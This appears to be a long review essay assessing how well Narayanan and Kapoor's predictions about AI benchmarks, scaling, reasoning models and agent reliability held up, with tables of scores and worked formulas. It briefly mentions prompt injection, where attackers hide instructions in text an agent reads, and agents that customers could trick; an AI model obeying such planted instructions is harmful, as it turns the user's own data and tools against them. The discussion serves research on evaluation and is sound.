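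The bar result looked weaker once other people examined it. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, argued that the top-10% figure may have come from comparing GPT-4 with people who had already failed the exam at least once (Fast Company Middle East, *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?*). GPT-4 also did particularly badly on the essays compared with practicing lawyers. Martínez told the New York State Bar Association that this suggested GPT-4 has trouble with tasks closer to a lawyer's daily work (*Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*).

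Researchers now have much better evidence because they have started giving models real work. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, though GPT-6 Astra scores 96% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the top two on Epoch's capabilities index, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

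Results on tax work look worse. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 professional tax assignments, in which a model must search client records and notice issues the client may have overlooked. The best model passed 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. I would be cautious about these results because Surge sells data to AI developers, so it benefits from finding gaps, and because its threshold is strict. A model that met nine-tenths of the requirements on every assignment would score zero.

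Sixty-five percent on real work is also a substantial score. When an Epoch researcher first tried to automate his own job, AI failed all the tasks. Scores on real work have thus been rising along with exam scores, which would be odd if exams were almost uninformative. "Almost nothing" was therefore too strong, but the narrower claim of March 2023, that passing the bar doesn't show a system can do a lawyer's job, was correct.

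Part of the difficulty is that the most useful abilities are often the hardest to test. Reiter (2025), in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*, credits a review of AI in law by Kapoor and others with this point about legal work, and adds that very few people use LLMs to solve the math problems that fill standard benchmarks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues, in *Measuring what matters*, examined 445 LLM benchmarks with a team of 29 expert reviewers and found recurring weaknesses in how they defined and measured what the benchmarks were meant to test.

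Narayanan and Kapoor also repeated a common complaint that benchmarks reduce many abilities to one number. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on one popular index, from Epoch, but lower on another, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke Epoch's index down by subject and found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. A programmer who chose between the two by Epoch's overall ranking would have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

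### Results that others can't repeat

In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor added that research on LLMs is hard to reproduce because companies control the models and keep changing them. That March, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Without the original model, a researcher who gets a different result can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the model was different. OpenAI later offered researchers access for a limited time. It also kept fixed versions of its newer models, but only for three months.

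That July, many people took a paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. In one test, the researchers had asked the March and June versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and the June version did far worse. But all 500 numbers were prime. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 numbers that weren't. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime", so on an even mix of primes and non-primes both would have scored about 50%, no better than chance. The model's behavior had changed, but it had been bad at identifying primes all along.

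Scores still depend heavily on the setup. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5 got 55.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, but OpenAI's table, where models could use tools, lists 63.8%. Company demonstrations can be impossible to check. In May 2026 Google announced that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the prompt, code or logs. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the agents had copied existing code.

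Independent testers have fixed part of the reproducibility problem by running every model the same way. Epoch did this for the mathematics scores reported in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and its 88% for Fable 5 matches the figure OpenAI later published. The critics' complaint was right, though it applies less to standard benchmarks than it did in 2023.

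### What did the score cost?

In April 2024, Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan argued in *AI leaderboards are no longer useful* that accuracy figures for AI agents are useless unless the cost is also reported. An LLM's output is partly random, so a system can often raise its score by trying again.

Suppose a cheap model has a 60% chance of solving any given programming problem, and each attempt costs one cent. Each problem comes with a few example tests, so a short script can run the model's answer and ask again if it fails, up to three attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

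1 − (1 − 0.6)³ = 1 − 0.064 = 0.936

The script makes 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 attempts per problem on average, so 100 problems cost $1.56. Suppose an elaborate agent solves 94% of them at $1 per problem. A leaderboard that lists only accuracy would rank the agent first, although it costs 64 times as much for nearly the same result.

The real figures were similar. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) ran several systems five times each on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The systems included LDB and LATS, published agents that test and revise their own code, and the simple alternative, which made up to five attempts, with slightly more randomness in the later ones.

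| System | Average accuracy | Average cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| GPT-4, up to five attempts | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Retrying helped less than the formula predicts. If each of five attempts had an independent 89.6% chance of success, GPT-4 would have solved almost every problem, so it must have kept failing on the same few problems or written wrong answers that passed the example tests. Even so, GPT-4 with retries matched the best agent's accuracy for less than half the price. The researchers recommended plotting accuracy against cost to find the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on both.

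Kapoor and his colleagues also couldn't reproduce published results. The paper on LDB reported 95.1% for one version, but the best of their five new runs reached 91.5%. The paper also listed GPT-4 alone at 75.0%, while they measured 89.6%. A baseline that is too low makes any agent look better.

HumanEval was an easy benchmark, and they acknowledged that GPT-4 had probably seen its problems in training, which would inflate the simple method's score. They left open whether planning and debugging would help on harder tasks. They also limited their argument about cost to people choosing a product. A forecaster may care more about whether an expensive system can do something at all, since prices tend to fall.

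For buyers the advice has held up well. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Reporting practice has only partly caught up. Artificial Analysis publishes such costs, while OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra give each model's best score at any level of effort. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues credited Google for disclosing that its operating system cost $916.92, because many of the evaluations they had surveyed gave no cost. *Metrics of model ability* (2026) sensibly proposes that a raw score is fine if extra spending hardly changes it, but that the measure has to take spending into account if more spending keeps raising the score.

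### Saturated benchmarks and unautomated jobs

By 2025 the two critics expected models to beat most of the tests they distrusted. They said so that November in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay they wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. Those three had helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people.

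In July 2025 Kapoor, Larsen and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the five together and wrote the first draft of the essay.

They agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or outscore expert humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and that a single system might do this without special tuning for each test. Narayanan and Kapoor added that the benchmarks were poor measures of the abilities they were meant to test, so superhuman scores on SWE-bench wouldn't mean that AI could start replacing software engineers. The other three agreed that the gap between scores and usefulness was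 important, but thought it was smaller. They regarded some tests of AI research skills as important evidence of how close AI research was to being automated.

OpenAI's tables from September 2026 cover several of the benchmarks they named, along with others of the same kind.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score | Saturated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Abstract visual puzzles | 98.5% | Yes |
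| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder visual puzzles | 95.0% | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar interactive environments | 99.9% | Yes |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96.0% | Yes |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very difficult mathematics | 97.6% | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert academic questions | 65.0% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 57.9% | No |

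The ARC-AGI-3 score needs qualifying because OpenAI ran the test with its own software and changed two settings. But Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said that Astra had effectively reached human parity. SWE-bench Verified was never saturated. The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI abandoned it, and some of the remaining problems were nearly impossible to pass fairly.

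The forecast is not yet due, and it could hardly fail because it only called saturation possible. Still, saturation looks well on track. So far, the evidence from Epoch and the tax assignments supports the claim that saturation wouldn't make jobs easy to automate.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected to the "poor construct validity" of benchmarks before most of these scores came out, and in 2023 they had already asked for studies of professionals using AI in their actual work instead. That is a decent defense against the complaint a skeptic could make, that the objection is too convenient because a critic can raise it against any benchmark as soon as AI does well on it.

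Benchmark trends did forecast real gains. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath early in 2026. By September the best score was almost 98%, and mathematicians were reading AI proofs of open problems. Coding scores also rose for years, and in May 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues themselves wrote of "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods. Extrapolating the scores, as the evaluator METR does with the length of tasks AI can complete, would have predicted both developments better than dismissing benchmarks altogether.

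Both successes came in fields where software can check much of the work, which makes it easier to build benchmarks and train models. Software can check less of the work in tax advice and research planning, where the gap between a model's test scores and the quality of its work is still large.

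## Were they right about the limits of making models larger?

Until 2024, the most dependable way to improve a language model was to make it larger and train it on more text. Many people in the industry expected this to keep working for years, perhaps all the way to AGI. In June 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor disputed that in *AI scaling myths*, a post on AI Snake Oil.

### What a scaling law predicts

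During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each time, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more likely. The error that remains is the loss. A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers add parameters and data. DeepMind researchers published the best-known one in 2022, after fitting it to more than 400 models:

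L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which remains because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The other constants come from fitting the formula to experiments, and both exponents are roughly 0.3.

Such a small exponent makes improvement expensive. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data cut the avoidable part of the loss, L − E, about in half. The computation needed for training grows roughly in proportion to N × D, so that halving takes about 100 times as much of it. Suppose a model starts 0.8 above the minimum:

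| Avoidable loss | Increase in computation for this step | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.8 to 0.6 | About 7 times | About 7 times |
| From 0.6 to 0.4 | About 15 times | About 100 times |
| From 0.4 to 0.2 | About 100 times | About 10,000 times |

Every row shows the same 0.2 reduction in loss, but a buyer can't use the formula to work out what that reduction is worth. Interconnects' *Scaling realities* points out that a scaling law relates loss to training computation, and that a lower loss doesn't have to mean the model performs better for its users.

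### The argument of June 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the law but thought people had misread it. It predicts perplexity, a version of the loss that amounts to the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Users care about new abilities, and no comparable law predicts when those appear. They conceded in a footnote that abilities might become predictable if someone found a measure that changed smoothly, but such a measure is hard to find for tasks that combine several skills.

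Narayanan and Kapoor thought the limits of making models larger depended mainly on whether LLMs can do tasks unlike those in their training data. If they can't, more data stops helping once it covers all the tasks it ever will. Narayanan and Kapoor called the evidence incomplete but leaned towards thinking LLMs can't, because LLMs did poorly on benchmarks of learning unfamiliar tasks.

They also thought developers were already using all the readily available text. People often suggested transcribing YouTube's 150 billion minutes of video. Continuous speech at 150 words a minute would yield about 22 trillion words. But much of YouTube is music, still images or game footage, so the two put the real total well below the 15 trillion tokens that Meta had already used for its Llama 3 models, and expected filtering to remove at least nine-tenths of what was left. They wrote that there is always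 more data, but that it costs more and more to get, especially now that copyright holders want payment.

Developers can train models on synthetic data, which is itself generated by models. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers used it to fill particular gaps, for example in mathematics or in languages with little text online, and that it wouldn't replace human writing in bulk. The one spectacular success they knew of was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used a great deal of calculation to play good games against itself, trained on those games, and then played better ones. Go is self-contained, and its rules determine who won. They thought the same approach might be valuable for writing code but expected such fields to be "the exception rather than the rule".

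Finally, models seemed to be shrinking. Companies had stopped publishing model sizes, so the two used prices as a rough guide. GPT-4o cost a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least as good, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus and was better. Cost was already holding back many applications, so they doubted that building bigger models made business sense, even if size brought new abilities. They still expected training computation to keep growing, because a small model needs longer training to match a large one.

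They saw "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", a claim that didn't cover larger models combined with new methods. They committed to almost nothing about timing, writing that there might be "a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left" or that scaling might already be over. They compared it to processor speeds, which stopped rising in the 2000s when manufacturers decided that further increases weren't worth the cost. The earlier trend had shown no sign that this would happen.

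A month earlier, in a May 2024 New York Times essay on AI hype, Julia Angwin had suggested that AI might not get much better any time soon because companies were running short of new data and energy. Angwin had led ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, which reported that the tool wrongly labeled Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. She was expressing a doubt more than making a forecast, but the improvement she doubted began within four months. Her premise about data was much the same as Narayanan and Kapoor's, and the conclusion follows from it only if training models on more text is the only way to improve them.

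### The swing to pessimism

In late 2024, three news organizations reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had run into problems with their next models. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and probably the best-known advocate of scaling, now said that the 2010s had been the age of scaling. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs, had warned since 2022 that scaling would hit a wall, and he told Time that "now it seems like we are stuck".

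That December, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare scaling dead. The reports contained very little new information. A company might have held back a larger model because it was hardly better than GPT-4, or because of technical problems that engineers would eventually fix, and outsiders couldn't tell which. Outsiders also didn't know whether anyone had tried training on YouTube videos rather than their transcripts.

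They concluded that people should stop deferring to industry insiders. Sutskever had reason to promote scaling while OpenAI was raising money, and reason to talk it down once he ran a startup with much less money. The point about incentives is fair, but insiders who promised continued rapid progress were right about the pace, even though the progress came from a different method than the one they had promoted.

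OpenAI had already taken that route in September 2024 with o1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. This uses more computation when the model answers, instead of during training. Narayanan and colleagues expected the approach to bring rapid gains in the short term, mainly in coding and mathematics, where written working helps and answers are easier to check than to find. They expected little improvement in writing or translation. For example, a model can't work out the meaning of an idiom in a rarely written language by reasoning if the idiom wasn't in its training data. Early results for o1 fitted these expectations, with large gains on mathematics and physics exams, smaller ones in biology and almost none in English.

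Another way to spend computation is to generate answers until one passes a check, as in the retry method that Kapoor and colleagues had tested on coding problems earlier that year. They now had doubts about how far it could go. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts at a program are correct, and another 3% are wrong but slip past the tests. If the model retries until something passes, the share of accepted programs that are correct is

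2 / (2 + 3) = 40%

and no number of further attempts will raise it. In many realistic coding setups, their research found, performance peaked after about ten attempts and then fell. The flawed tests that OpenAI later found in its coding benchmarks suggest that imperfect checks are common.

They predicted that, in the longer run, improvement would become "uneven and less predictable" and depend more on new algorithms than on hardware spending.

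### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models improved so quickly because of how developers train them. After the usual training on text, they add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers:

1. The model receives a problem, such as a calculation or a program that has to pass certain tests.
2. It produces many attempts, each with its working.
3. Software marks the attempts.
4. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely, and the process repeats with other problems.

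This gets around part of the data shortage, because the model produces the worked solutions itself and people only have to supply problems and a way to mark the answers. The method closely resembles AlphaGo Zero's.

The best long-run measure of the effect is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scores below come from Epoch AI, except the last, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

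| Model | Released | Reasoning model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 (full version) | Yes | 143 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Yes | 174 |

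The two DeepSeek models are the cleanest comparison because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. Reasoning training added almost seven points in under a month, while the best non-reasoning models had been gaining about six points a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from February 2025, scored 142, twelve points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though each cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to Anthropic statements cited by Epoch AI.

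OpenAI, by contrast, bet heavily on size with GPT-4.5, and the model scored five points below o1, which the company had released two months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, who believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and regarded this as "a big disaster".

Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, more than twice the earlier rate. Narayanan and Kapoor had called trend extrapolation "baseless speculation" in June 2024, and it did fail, but by predicting scores that were too low, which they hadn't warned about. Extending the trend for non-reasoning models to November 2026 would have given a score of about 146. The record was 28 points higher, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

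Progress may now be outpacing even the faster trend. Epoch's line, fitted to models up to June 2026, predicted a score of 168 for early November, with a 90% range of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues mention AI's growing contribution to AI research as a possible cause of faster progress but caution that Fable 5.2's score is a single data point. Epoch's scores also shift as data and methods change. GPT-6 Astra's score went from 166 when Lee wrote about it to 169 by November.

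There are better reasons for caution about what the index covers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, but those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on a test that gives models five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the speed-up to April 2024, about five months before the first reasoning model, so either the date is imprecise or something else contributed.

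This is good support for the expectation that gains would be uneven, though nobody has a comparable long-run index for writing or translation, where Narayanan and colleagues expected the smallest gains. Their expectation that gains would be less predictable fared worse. All 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026 scored within about two points of a straight line. Epoch fitted the line after the scores were known, and an average over many benchmarks hides surprises on individual benchmarks, but the pattern is still very regular for a method they expected to be erratic.

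### Did size stop mattering?

For about a year, the critics seemed to be right. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times the computation of the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern, according to Transformer. Epoch AI estimates that it instead used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch thought the next flagship model would probably use more again.

The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run it knows of, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than ten times the figure for GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly expected training computation to keep rising, but their suggestion that scaling might "already be done" did not hold up.

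By 2026 the developers also appeared, from the outside, to be building bigger models again. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to "big bets" on pretraining, the initial training on text, along with reinforcement learning and alignment. Anthropic introduced its Mythos class above its Opus models and charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, twice the price of Opus 4.8. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves use price as a rough guide to a model's size, and by that guide Mythos 5 is larger. Outsiders guess that training the first Mythos model took around 10^27 operations.

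So their doubt about the business case looked justified when GPT-4.5 disappointed, but it looks weak now. They did have a point about what buyers want. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the top models had become so close in capability that competition was moving towards cost, reliability and practical usefulness.

It is harder to judge whether text is running short, because companies don't disclose what they train on. One outside estimate suggests that the largest models of 2026 still had enough, but that models from about 2027 onwards will have to reuse a lot of it. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor were right about the constraint but expected it a few years too early. Growth in computation could also slow after 2027 unless companies add chips faster. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of that growth since 2018, and companies can't keep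 lengthening them indefinitely.

The reasoning models showed that the critics were right that larger training runs weren't enough, since the fastest progress came only after developers added something else. But the expectation that progress would slow was wrong. Angwin and Marcus had come closest to stating that expectation outright. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised a plateau as a possibility in June, and by December they were saying it was impossible to predict whether progress would slow.

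The critics named the method that would work and the sort of field where it would work, but they wrongly treated those fields as a minor exception. The fields included most of programming and mathematics, and a good part of the work of building AI. The claim about AGI has held so far, but it deserves only modest credit, because no leading developer still relies on scaling alone.

### Disappointment with GPT-5

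When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many people found it underwhelming, and interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology essay surged. The two called this reaction strange in a September post on AI as Normal Technology, and asked how solid anyone's evidence could be if one product release changed their view of where AI was heading. They expected AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so a weak model was no evidence for their view.

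They were right not to count GPT-5 as support for their view, because it wasn't weak. Its score of 150 fell almost exactly on the trend line for its release date. They thought OpenAI had concentrated on usability. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. GPT-5 greatly increased that share by automatically choosing when to reason.

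They applied the same rule to good news, saying that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view either. That is consistent, but it leaves fewer ways to test their view. *AI scaling myths* was an argument about capabilities, so capability scores could count against it, and some have. Only evidence about how people and organizations use AI can count for or against the 2025 view, with one exception. In a footnote, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

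## Were they right about AI agents?

An AI agent acts for its user, for example by editing files or buying tickets, so its mistakes can do more damage than a wrong answer from a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2024 that agents are less dependable than their best performances suggest. Narayanan uses the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between what a system can do at least sometimes and what it does correctly every time.

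In August 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor used an AI travel agent to illustrate the gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good*. An agent that books the right destination 90% of the time is capable of the task but will fail as a product, because people expect it to work every time, like ordinary software. Software that targets advertisements can guess wrong quite often, because it only has to beat the alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor added that the techniques that get a system to 90% are unlikely to get it to 100%.

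### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The agent looks excellent on any single step but fails almost two-thirds of its tasks. To complete 90% of them, it would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

*AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper on agent testing by Kapoor and colleagues, described this weakness in STeP, then the top agent on WebArena. That benchmark has 812 tasks on copies of real websites, and STeP's developers had written fixed rules for those tasks. To open a user's profile, for example, STeP added a set ending to the web address, a shortcut that would fail if the site changed its addresses. An agent may need dozens of such rules for one task, so even a small chance of each one failing adds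 up. STeP's score of 35.8% was more than double that of the best agent in the original WebArena paper, but it was a poor guide to how STeP would do on other sites. Of the 17 agent benchmarks the researchers examined, only five had set aside, or planned to set aside, unseen tasks that would expose such shortcuts.

The 36% figure assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. Suppose instead that it notices a share d of its errors and can redo each of those steps once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

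0.95 + 0.05 × d × 0.95

| Share of errors the agent notices | Success on one step | Success on all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
| Half | 97.4% | 59% |
| Four in five | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.8% | 95% |

An agent that noticed every error would be as reliable over 20 steps as it used to be on one, but only if it could undo the steps that went wrong. A coding agent can restore the old version of a file, but an agent that has bought a nonrefundable ticket to the wrong city can't get the money back. Real errors also aren't independent, since one early misreading can spoil everything that follows.

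Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, told Narayanan in an April 2025 dialogue in the magazine Asterisk that she suspected agents lacked one or two key abilities, such as noticing and correcting their own errors (Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). Once those abilities reached human level, developers might not need to collect huge amounts of data to make agents reliable. Narayanan replied that he thought a long delay most likely, though "it's not logically required". He expected much of the learning to happen inside real organizations doing real work, and he had seen no sign that more computation alone could solve the problem.

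### The other obstacles to useful products

Reliability was one of five obstacles in the August 2024 post, along with cost, privacy, security and the user interface. Fixing one can make another worse.

Retrying a task makes success more likely, but every attempt costs money. The price of a given level of ability had fallen more than a hundredfold in 18 months. Narayanan and Kapoor still expected cost to matter, because developers could spend the savings on more retries, but they said it might soon stop being a serious concern for most uses. An assistant also needs access to its user's email and other personal data, which creates a privacy problem and makes it a target for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Asking the user to approve each important action would prevent many mistakes, but if the user had to approve every step of booking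 a flight, the assistant would save them little work.

The two expected it to take "a decade or more rather than a year or two" to solve these problems and fit the products into organizations. It is too early to judge that prediction. Coding tools have advanced much faster than that timeline suggests, but general assistants have not.

### CORE-Bench went from 21% to 95%

In September 2024 the Princeton group published *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark meant to be closer to real work. It tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code and data. People often struggle to do this. In a 2022 challenge to reproduce machine-learning research, volunteers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 papers that came with code and data.

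The researchers built the test as follows:

1. They chose 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science from CodeOcean, a site that hosts runnable research code, and checked that the code worked.
2. They wrote questions about the results, such as the accuracy of a model or the correlation shown in a particular plot.
3. They turned each paper into three tasks. In the easy one, the agent gets the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers. In the medium one, it also has to run the code, with a file that sets up the right software. In the hard one it gets only the authors' instructions, so it has to install the software and work out the right command for itself.
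4. They counted a task as solved only if the agent answered every question correctly.

The best agent, which used GPT-4o, solved 60% of the easy tasks and 21% of the hard ones. Siegel and colleagues wrote that agents had vast room for improvement and would have to reproduce existing research before they could do new research.

For the next year the scores on the hard tasks rose unevenly. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, but only 26.7% for GPT-5, released that August. Both ran on CORE-Agent, the Princeton group's scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools, remember what it has done and act on its own).

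Then Nicholas Carlini, who works at Anthropic, ran Claude Opus 4.5 with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, as the scaffold. The model's score rose from 42% to 78%. Carlini also found grading errors. The Princeton group checked them, accepted answers on eight tasks that its software had marked wrong, and dropped a task whose data was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%, leaving two failures. On 3 December 2025, less than 15 months after the benchmark appeared, Kapoor announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

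The same model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the group's standard setup, and 78% with Claude Code, so the standard setup had missed almost half of what the model could do. Kapoor wasn't sure why. Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. With the older Claude Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent had beaten Claude Code by almost ten points.

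Kapoor also explained why nobody had spotted the grading errors earlier. When the best agents solved about a fifth of the tasks, few got far enough to produce a correct answer in an unexpected way. The last unsolved tasks on a benchmark are often the ones with faulty grading, so a score that stalls at 80% may reflect flaws in the test more than the agents' limits.

He pointed out that real reproduction could still be harder. The group had left out papers whose code took more than 45 minutes to run and asked for only a few results from each paper. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) adds that CodeOcean favors papers that are already reproducible, and that only 28 of the 90 papers come from social science. The group planned to run agents on a second, private set of papers and then on a large number of ordinary ones.

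Narayanan and Kapoor didn't predict how quickly agents would solve CORE-Bench, so there is no forecast to check. But they designed it for construct validity, which they found missing in other benchmarks, and agents solved it about as quickly as the others. This makes it harder to attribute agents' rapid progress to poorly designed benchmarks.

### Has reliability improved?

CORE-Bench measures how often an agent succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted to know how far people could depend on one, and borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They defined twelve measures in four groups:

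- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time it repeats a task.
- Robustness: whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools.
- Predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

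The main measure of consistency shows why accuracy isn't enough. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, then

C = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

Two agents can both be right 60% of the time and have very different values of C. One solves the same 12 tasks out of 20 on every attempt and always fails the other eight, so p is always 1 or 0 and C is 1. The other solves each of the 20 tasks on three attempts out of five, so p is 0.6 and C is only 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but there are no tasks the second agent solves every time.

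Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. They ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways and made tools fail a fifth of the time.

Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks follow a more fixed routine than GAIA's web searches. Agents handled broken tools well but could still fail when a request was reworded. The most recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate.

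On GAIA, models got no better at telling which of their own answers were wrong, and some recent ones got worse. This bears directly on Cotra's argument, because an agent that doesn't know which tasks it has failed can't know what to redo. But the researchers measured this by asking for a confidence score at the end of each task, and an agent may be better at noticing a problem along the way, especially if it gets an error message.

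There are good reasons to be cautious about the headline finding. A model that used to fail a task every time and now solves it half the time falls from 1 to 0 on the consistency formula, although users would call that progress. Rabanser and colleagues noticed this effect in some models, which were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they kept failing. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and neither was Claude Code or its OpenAI rival, Codex, which is a serious limitation given what happened with CORE-Bench. All 15 models, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 2026, came out before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

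Errors in the tests can make agents look either worse or better than they are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) found that the original τ-bench evaluations understated agents' ability by about half. It also found that some models with good scores, even on a measure that requires five successes in a row, would probably do very badly with customers who tried to trick them.

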